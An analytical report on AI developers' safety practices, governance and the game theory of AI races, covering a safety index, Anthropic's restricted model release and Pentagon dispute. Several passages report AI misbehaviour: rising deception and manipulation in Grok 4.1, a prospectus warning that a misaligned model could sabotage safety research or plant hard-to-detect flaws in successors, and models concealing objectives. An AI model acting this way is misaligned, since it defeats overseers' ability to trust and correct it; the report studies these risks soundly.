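The number of outside testers a company named doesn't match its overall ranking. Meta, in fourth place, named eight, while Anthropic named one. Meta's outside testers finished before the company began using the model widely internally. OpenAI's were still testing GPT-5.5 for dangers when its staff began using it widely.

Even the leading companies gave testers only short access to their models. At both OpenAI and Google, the longest continuous access any tester had before release was between two and three weeks. Both companies offered model versions with some safeguards removed, which lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. OpenAI also showed some testers the model's written reasoning.

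Testers don't fully control what the public learns. They need OpenAI's approval to publish findings from pre-release tests, and OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system card. Google summarises testers' findings itself. Both companies pay at least some of their testers, and both say payment doesn't depend on the results. OpenAI reports no financial ties with the American and British government institutes or with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

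None of the nine companies reported hiring independent experts to review its safety tests, including whether staff ran them properly and interpreted the results correctly. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor each year from 2028. The auditor will check whether the company has followed its safety framework, which is a narrower question than whether its tests are good.

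Companies also differ in which flaws they pay outsiders to find. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on its biological safeguards. xAI's programme pays for ordinary security faults but not for faults in the model's behaviour, such as a way to make Grok explain how to make a weapon.

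### Who can block a release

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks. A framework can set detailed safeguard requirements without making clear who has the power to enforce them.

OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without top executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives its board no power over release decisions, and xAI's framework names neither a decision-maker nor an oversight body. xAI found in its own tests that deception and manipulation had increased in Grok 4.1, but it had no procedure linking such results to release decisions.

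Reviewers rated Anthropic's framework as the most detailed. It has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee responsible for carrying it out, and provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports and of whether staff followed the framework's procedures. Anthropic relies heavily on the officer's judgement. For example, it decided that Claude Opus 4.7 could not yet replace its researchers based partly on the officer's impressions from talking to employees and watching them work. That may be a sensible approach when no test settles the question, but outsiders can't repeat the assessment.

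Reviewers also marked down Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pause pledges.

### Chinese developers

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai have no published safety frameworks, but Chinese law requires them to register their algorithms with the authorities, assess security before release, label AI-generated content and make their models refuse certain requests. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service and, in criminal cases, prison. A national technical standard sets out how to do the security assessment. It is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has obeyed the binding rules.

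China's AI rules mostly concern content, data and registration. No binding national rule or finished standard there deals explicitly with frontier risks such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping control. A draft standard from Shanghai lists such dangers, but its detailed testing requirements cover only cyberattacks. The national AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends regular testing for loss of control but is not legally binding. A Chinese developer may therefore face stricter supervision than an American one over what its chatbot says, but less pressure to test for catastrophic misuse.

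The three companies also differ from one another. Z.ai answered the institute's survey and said it had commissioned no external testing before release. Reviewers credited it with some safety research, incident-handling procedures and precautions for internal use. Cumming noted that its chief executive also signed a call to ban superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support. Alibaba has safety staff in both its model team and its wider security department, and reviewers praised it for disclosing signs of misalignment. DeepSeek disclosed almost nothing relevant about V4.

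The institute warns that Chinese companies may have fewer reasons to publish voluntary commitments, since they deal with regulators through other channels. If so, they may do more in private than an F for risk assessment suggests. Even so, people outside China who download these companies' models have almost no published evidence on the most serious risks.

### Does the index penalise open models?

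In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral said that the index penalises open-weight developers and that its customers can add the safety controls their work requires. Mistral also argued that it is itself a risk for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone else, and that openly available models allow independent scrutiny.

This argument has some merit. The index gives credit for work such as monitoring for abuse, which a company can't do once its customers run the model themselves. Open weights also let researchers study a model without asking the developer for permission, which is more access than most external testers of closed models get.

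But the objection doesn't explain Mistral's last place. Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, a report from the news agency AFP, notes that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also release many open-weight models, and all three scored higher. A company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework and test for dangerous abilities before release. Such tests matter more for an open model because its maker can't recall it, and a criminal who downloads the weights won't add the filters that a customer building a banking assistant could.

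Mistral says it complies with the European Union's AI law. In September, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, accused leading AI companies of using the safety debate to cover for their "negligence" (reported by CNBC and relayed in Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026)). His criticism, even if correct, wouldn't make up for the missing tests at Mistral.

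### How much of the ranking survives

The index's biggest weakness is that it can grade what companies disclose more easily than what they do. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume they are true. It couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish that information. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* therefore treats the scores as a guide to how companies govern themselves rather than a guarantee that their models are safe.

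The current harms domain depends least on what companies choose to reveal, because it includes other organisations' tests of the models. Google's C in this domain is only one step above the C- of Alibaba and Z.ai, which both scored higher than Meta and xAI. In risk assessment, Google has a C+, while Alibaba and Z.ai each have an F. So a good part of the gap between American and Chinese developers comes from differences in what they document.

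The survey may have affected the ranking as well. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, and they took the first five places. Their answers gave reviewers more evidence they could give credit for, although companies with good practices may also be more willing to answer. Only 0.01 points separate fifth and sixth place, so the survey alone could account for that gap.

The publisher's views could also affect the grades. The institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and Axios notes that several of the reviewers share its serious concerns about advanced AI. Such a panel may well grade harshly, which would lower every company's grade without changing the order. But a few indicators could change the order, because companies get credit for completing the institute's own survey, for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that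 the institute lists among its projects, and for their stance on AI safety laws. A company could reasonably oppose a particular law and still test its models well.

The institute's text doesn't always match its evidence either. The institute praises Meta for a bug bounty that covers catastrophic risks, but its evidence sheet describes a programme limited to privacy and security. Two reviewers considered OpenAI's testing the broadest, although the sheet lists no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5. Reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, even though several other companies were also seeking defence contracts.

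Other ratings can only partly check the index's results. SaferAI, a non-profit, rates companies' safety frameworks, but the index borrows SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so agreement between the two would prove little. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose about their models, is more independent. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report also finds that frontier developers nearly always publish results from capability tests but seldom from tests of safety, fairness and similar qualities. The transparency averages come from different researchers using a different method, and they support the panel's low opinion of the industry as a whole, though they can't confirm that Anthropic belongs in first place.

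Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators within each domain, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot measure how much they disagreed. The effect of the weighting between domains is easier to test. Google has a better grade in every domain than each of the six companies below it, so no reweighting of the six domains could put any of them above it. OpenAI matches or beats Google in every domain. Anthropic leads OpenAI in every domain except risk assessment, where they share a letter grade and OpenAI has a slightly higher underlying score.

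The lower rankings are less certain. Judging by the letter grades, Alibaba would overtake Meta if the current harms domain counted for about two-fifths of the total instead of one-sixth, and xAI would rise from seventh to about fifth if that domain were left out. Mistral has the lowest or joint-lowest grade in every domain, but much of this is due to missing evidence.

The gap between the top three and the rest is therefore the firmest result, and anyone can check much of it by comparing the companies' published tests. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is plausible but modest, and OpenAI used more outside groups for testing. Meta's lead over xAI is also credible because Meta tested much more and involved many outsiders. The exact order of the last five companies means little. These findings describe practices up to June 2026, before changes such as Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators.

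## Does a company that puts alignment first behave differently?

Anthropic's founders say they set up the company largely to help the world gain from AI and avoid its dangers. Twice in 2026, it gave up business for the sake of caution. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models without two restrictions, and later, in April, it kept a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. Such choices are better evidence of a company's priorities than a mission statement, which is easy to write. The strength of this evidence depends on what Anthropic lost, what it may have gained, and what its rivals did in the same position.

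### Who controls each company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, this legal form requires its directors to balance that purpose, shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people the company affects. The law therefore allows them to choose safety over profit but seldom forces them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance, so members of the public who think the company is reckless cannot.

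Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus describes control as divided between two groups. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. It can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and has to work through the directors it chooses. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide.

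The special share matters a lot because the founders own little of the company. Dario Amodei has about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The seven founders' holdings in the prospectus add up to roughly 1.7 billion shares. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values the company at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83, which implies about 13 billion shares. The founders would therefore have about 13% of the votes if each share carried one vote.

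The Trust has less power than one might expect from its four directors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, which he calls "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. The Trust would have more say once enough founders had left. Until then, Anthropic's caution depends mostly on seven people who have worked together since leaving OpenAI.

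OpenAI has a similar structure, with a rule on safety that is stricter on paper than Anthropic's duty to balance. A non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that on questions of safety and security these directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A critic interviewed by Fortune expects OpenAI to ask for changes to the agreement if its structure gets in the way of selling shares to the public.

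OpenAI's history shows that a board's formal power may have little effect in practice. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him but couldn't run the company without the staff who wanted him back.

| Developer | Who controls it | What directors may put before profit |
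|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust elects four of seven directors; the founders have 50.1% of most other votes | Public purpose and people affected, balanced against profit |
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation appoints the directors | The mission alone on safety and security; otherwise a balance |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose two founders hold about half the votes | No special public duty |
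| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes | No special public duty |
| xAI | SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | No special public duty |

Directors of ordinary companies can still spend money on safety, since courts rarely second-guess a business decision made in good faith. Shareholders could not easily stop Zuckerberg or Musk from delaying a model. But founder control also lets founders resist shareholders who want more caution. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that Meta resisted activist investors for years over children's safety, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns.

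In the cases available, a company's legal form predicts its conduct poorly. Google DeepMind has no mission-controlled board, yet it scored close to OpenAI in the July safety index. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, CNBC reported the following year. When it did so, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. A company may adopt a protective structure because its leaders are already cautious, and if they change their minds, they can often change the structure too.

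### Staff, computing power and research

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that his group had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported soon afterwards that the team had never received the promised fifth. In October 2024 OpenAI closed a second group, which advised on readiness for highly capable AI. OpenAI continued its safety work by moving many of the researchers to other teams, but it no longer had these two groups, whose leaders could argue for that work.

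Leike's account has some weight because he had run the team, though he also had a grievance and soon joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance staff, took a greater financial risk to criticize the company. He left in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped this condition for keeping the shares. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, although he could still have misjudged the company.

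Anthropic has also lost safety staff. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026, saying in a public letter that he had found it hard to let values govern actions. Still, more well-known safety researchers have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic than in the other direction. This suggests that specialists saw a difference between the two companies, or at least preferred the work at Anthropic.

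Headcounts would be a more systematic measure. Using a rough estimate, Olson (2026) suggests in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people in an industry spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and Olson compares the investment in safety roles to a rounding error. However, the estimate depends on job titles, so it may leave out an engineer who spends half her time making a coding model less likely to delete files and include a policy specialist who never works on a model.

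Computing power would be harder to misclassify, but companies seldom publish a useful breakdown of it. The estimate of Anthropic's research computing drawn from its prospectus combines safety experiments with training and internal use, so nobody can tell from it whether alignment received a twentieth of the total or a third.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They grouped the papers by approach and asked whether a company had a commercial reason to pursue each one. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it a better product as well as safer in some ways, so even a company indifferent to safety would do it. They found little research and weak incentives to do more in three areas: deliberately building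 misaligned models to study, the safety of many AI systems acting together, and designs that would be safe from the start.

A company that invests in areas with no obvious product gives better evidence of its priorities than one that publishes twice as much about following instructions. Counting papers also misses work that companies keep secret for security reasons, and it becomes a weaker measure of effort as AI does more of the research. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) quotes a statement in Anthropic's prospectus that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research".

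### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is unusually good at finding faults in software. Companies can use this skill to repair their systems and criminals can use it to break into them, so it matters who gets the model first. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners access first, which let them repair faults before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic reported that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 faults of high or critical severity, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026). Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards to release such models broadly.

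The restriction meant forgoing sales of what was then Anthropic's most capable model. Even so, revenue more than doubled in the quarter when Anthropic was withholding it, from about $4.7 billion to about $11.5 billion, and the company made an operating profit of $974 million. The quarterly revenues are calculated from The Tech Portal's figures of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third quarter, which was 47% more than in the second. Revenue might have grown faster with a full release, but the restriction didn't put the business in danger.

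Anthropic did not keep later models from customers for long. By June, customers were using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then had to disable both for everyone because the Department of Commerce had imposed export restrictions on them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models. Much of the income the company gave up in April may have just been delayed by a few months.

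Limiting the model to 50 partners also benefited Anthropic. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell advertises its power, and serving 50 partners uses less of the company's scarce computing power than serving everyone would. A cyberattack traced to the model could also have brought lawsuits. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The episode still counts in Anthropic's favour, since it could have sold the model and chose to let others repair their software first. But a careful company with no special concern for humanity might have made the same choice, so the episode doesn't show whether Anthropic acted out of principle or prudence.

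### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026). By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei said in a public statement on 26 February that officials had threatened to remove Claude from their systems and to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that can shut a supplier out of government work. He still refused to drop the exclusions, arguing in part that current models were too unreliable to run weapons without human control.

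The government carried out the threats. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in March the Pentagon designated the company under two laws. That designation had usually applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. It affects more than the Pentagon's own purchases, because the government can also stop its contractors from using Claude.

Anthropic challenged both designations and has won one case and lost the other. In August a federal judge in California found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly and had wanted "to make a public example" of it, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation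 Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery, but the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also cited past cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, though Anthropic had since resolved them.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

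The two sides still disagree about what Anthropic refused. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would be much broader than the two exclusions. He argues that a company that supplies weapons-makers but won't help make weapons is by definition a risk. That is a reasonable argument for buying from someone else, but a weaker one for penalising contractors who use Claude. The California judge found that the government's motive for its first designation was punishment.

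The direct cost was modest, since the whole $200 million contract was worth less than 2% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. The indirect cost may be far higher. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in missed business, a figure that Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* describes as the company's own estimate, not damages set by a court. Anthropic is suing over its losses, so it has an interest in a high estimate. Despite the dispute, it raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest share offering on record.

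OpenAI's response is the closest comparison. Within about a day of Trump's order, it announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement reflected prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. But the contract allowed all lawful purposes and relied heavily on existing law and policy for its limits. Both companies claimed similar principles, but only Anthropic insisted on restrictions that would bind the military even if the law allowed more. OpenAI could argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army fights, and that a developer that works with the military can still influence how it uses AI.

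Of the two choices, this one is better evidence that Anthropic's stated priorities affect its conduct. Anthropic refused despite knowing of the threat, while a rival with similar stated principles accepted different terms. But the restrictions concern what governments do with AI more than whether a model pursues its developers' aims. The refusal therefore shows that Anthropic will accept losses for some principles, but doesn't establish that it would accept equal losses for alignment.

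### Military work and AI that builds AI

Anthropic does not object to military work in general. It holds that democracies should have strong AI, with a few uses excluded. Reviewers for the safety index criticised the company for taking part in military work. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, Freedom Bunker reports. American forces also used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera account relayed by Adevărul. Anthropic never promised to stay out of war, though people who expected that of a safety-minded company will see a contradiction.

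Anthropic's plan to keep ahead of rivals by using AI to build better AI is harder to reconcile with putting alignment first. In its prospectus, the company acknowledges that a misaligned model working inside it could sabotage safety research or introduce flaws into the training of its successors that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News. The company also acknowledges that models could arrive too quickly for it to test and safeguard them. Nolan adds that the models have become better at concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure their alignment.

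David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Its founders would answer that someone will build such systems anyway, that safety research needs access to the best models, and that AI can speed up safety research too. This answer holds only if safety work gains at least as much from automation as capability work does. There is a real risk that capability work gains more, because it is much easier to test whether a new method trains a model faster than to establish that a model isn't hiding its aims.

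Anthropic's prospectus is useful evidence because investors can sue over false statements in it. But its warnings are weaker evidence of concern than they seem, because listing a risk protects the company if the risk comes true, and its lawyers would want it there whatever the founders believed. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, reports that the company devotes 93 of 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mowshowitz still finds the document too mild. In his reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and plays down how much the company would pay for safety.

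The clauses that could deter investors are more telling. Anthropic warns that it may delay or abandon opportunities to serve its public purpose, and that its governance may lead to decisions against shareholders' financial interests, even in the long term. Investors bought the shares regardless. Their money also brought obligations. Anthropic has $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford to pause for some months, but not to lose sales for long.

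### Why might Anthropic behave differently?

A sincere concern for safety would explain both costly choices. The founders also took personal steps that fit this explanation, such as pledging 80% of their equity to charity. Amodei's holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so the pledge would leave him with some $4 billion. This reduces the role greed could play in his decisions but doesn't remove it, and he could still be motivated by a wish to win or to be the person who guides the technology. The charities would also receive more money if Anthropic grows.

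Customer demand is a more ordinary explanation. A bank or hospital wants a model that follows instructions, protects data and behaves predictably. Boston 25 News notes that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing safety, and the prospectus lists among the company's advantages a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". Demand for reliability can explain much of Anthropic's work on Claude's everyday behaviour. It doesn't explain the Pentagon dispute well, because the refusal risked losing the business of a large customer and its contractors, and most businesses have no stake in the rules for autonomous weapons.

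Recruitment explains this better. A small number of researchers can choose almost any employer, and some care enough about safety to give up money for it, as Kokotajlo did. If Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon, it might have lost people it couldn't replace, and losing a few of them could hurt more than losing a $200 million contract. In that case, the staff's priorities would be driving the company's conduct, whatever its leaders privately thought. Its caution would then be fairly durable while those people remained hard to replace, but less so as Claude took over their work.

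If public image were the main motive, Anthropic should take stands that people notice and be less strict about promises that few people follow. There is some evidence of this. In 2023 the company promised to define its fourth level of protection before releasing a model under the third, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* showed that it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without having fully defined the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old promise and that its website included a document discussing the change. The Pentagon dispute, by contrast, was very public. But image alone would be a weak reason to risk losing business in a fight with the American government, and when Anthropic refused the Pentagon, it couldn't have known that its revenue would keep climbing.

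The evidence shows that Anthropic's stated priorities have some effect on what it does. It is harder to tell whether the company acts from sincere concern or from a long-term interest in reputation and talent, because both motives would lead to the same actions as long as caution benefits the company over time. Anthropic's wealth makes its behavior harder still to interpret, because it made its costly choices while its revenue was multiplying, and no other company has faced quite the same decisions with the same money, customers and staff.

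A harder test would come if Anthropic fell behind and had to choose between an expensive precaution and catching up, particularly if the public would never learn of the choice. According to Mowshowitz's account of its prospectus, the company will accept embedded evaluators even if no other company does, but will slow its progress only if the rest of the industry does the same.

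## Why might competition among a few developers reduce caution?

A company can sincerely want to be careful and still skip precautions, because how much it loses by slowing down depends on how close its rivals are. Researchers have studied this problem with game theory, treating each developer as a player that chooses how much safety to give up for speed. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Researchers can use these models to work out which features of an industry put cautious developers at a disadvantage, but not to measure how dangerous AI is, because most of the numbers in them are assumptions.

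### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

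A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap *D*. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety more than *D* below the leader's. If it holds back, the leader wins and the runner-up can expect *s*(1 − *e*). If it undercuts the leader, it wins with a safety level just under *s* − *D*, which is also what it can expect to gain. So it holds back only if

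*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses *D*/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. At 0.4, the runner-up expects 0.2 whether it holds back (0.4 × 0.5) or undercuts (0.4 − 0.2). If the leader chose 0.6, the runner-up would expect 0.3 from holding back and 0.4 from undercutting, so it would cut its precautions to win. With enmity of 1, the highest level the leader can choose without being undercut is 0.2. It accepts the resulting 80% chance of disaster because it considers losing just as bad as a disaster.

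### Enmity, numbers and information

The leading labs probably have some enmity towards one another in this sense, since distrust led to the founding of three of them. In the model, reducing enmity never makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing so by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

More competitors usually make the race closer. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. If *µ* is 1, the capabilities of *n* teams divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 pieces of equal average length, so the average gap between the top two teams is 1/(*n* + 1). At *e* = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team, so it averages 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. The chance of disaster therefore rises from 67% to 83%.

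The teams may know less than this. If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose the same safety level *s*. Lowering its safety by a tiny amount *x* raises a team's chance of winning by *x*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. It also makes the team's own AI riskier by *x*, which matters only if the team wins, and its chance of winning is 1/*n*. The expected gain and loss are equal at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, a similar calculation gives *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so the least capable teams take the biggest risks.

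The table shows the chance of disaster that these formulas give when *µ* is 1.

| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest because no team knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Once teams know their own strength, it is less clear whether they should also know each other's. At an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer than private in the table, since a leader that can see it is far ahead can be careful and still expect to win. But with two teams at full enmity and *µ* of 2, the risk is 33% with private information and 42% with public.

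When *µ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners, which reduces the risk in every version of the model. A high *µ* can also reverse the effect of adding teams when information is private. With a *µ* of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two. In this case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

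Racing also makes the teams themselves worse off on average. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a formula for what a team can expect to gain before it knows its place in the race:

expected gain = *S*/*n* + (1 − *e*)*S*(*n* − 1)/*n*,

where *S* is the winner's average safety. With two teams at full enmity, racing gives each team 1/6. If both had committed themselves to complete safety in advance, each could have expected 1/2. The timing matters, though. A team that already knows it is behind gets nothing from such a deal at full enmity, because it will lose, and it considers a safe loss no better than a disaster.

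### Luck, laggards and safer technology

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study two states racing for a dangerous military technology and give the weaker one some chance. The leader's probability of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

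where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, and 98% if *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety buys a larger chance of victory.

Luck also changes how information affects risk. When rivals learn one another's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. The warning in *Racing to the Precipice* that too much information can increase risk therefore depends partly on its assumption that the top team always wins.

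A developer that falls behind may be more dangerous than one that is level with its rival. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model this in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where states can wait to learn more about a technology before using it. If the states are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard will gamble on a risky version, so the danger falls if it catches up. With moderate hostility or a weak laggard, the laggard holds back until it has caught up, which makes a close race more dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links being behind to recklessness, though in a simplified game.

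Stafford and his co-authors also find that safety advances can make states bolder. Suppose a developer uses a modest version of a technology with a 5% risk of disaster because the powerful version has a 20% risk. Researchers then reduce the powerful version's risk to 12%, and the developer switches to it. The developer's risk has more than doubled, even though the technology has become safer. This applies when developers are holding back their riskiest systems. If they were already using the powerful version, the same advance would reduce their risk.

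### When companies can hold back together

Each company's best choice may depend on what it expects its rival to do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two companies play a game over many rounds. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), safe development in this game moves a company forward 1 step per round, and unsafe development moves it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earns the company more each round, but it builds up a risk that can wipe out the company's own winnings.

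A company that always chooses safety expects 59 points against a rival that does the same. Always choosing unsafe development against that rival would give it an expected 121.6 points multiplied by its chance of escaping the accumulated risk. Unsafe development therefore scores higher against a safe rival only if the maximum risk is below about 51.5%. Above 92.1%, safety scores higher whatever the rival does. Between these figures, a company does best by copying its rival, so the two can remain either both safe or both unsafe.

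In cases like this, trust makes a practical difference. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, express it as a probability *p* that the other company will be careful. A company should be careful too if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

In this formula, *a* is the company's payoff when both companies are careful, and *b* is its payoff when it alone is careful. It gets *c* when it alone cuts precautions and *d* when both do. If these payoffs are 10, 0, 8 and 4, caution is the better choice when the company is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful. If a greater danger of accidents reduces *d* from 4 to 1, the threshold falls to one-third. But if cutting precautions against a careful rival yields 12 instead of 8, caution is never the better choice, however sure the company is of its rival. Something would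 then have to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating, to give the company a reason to be careful.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which companies respond to the current state of the race. If the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are possible, and at high risk only restraint is. Faster safety research and greater patience about future profits also favour restraint.

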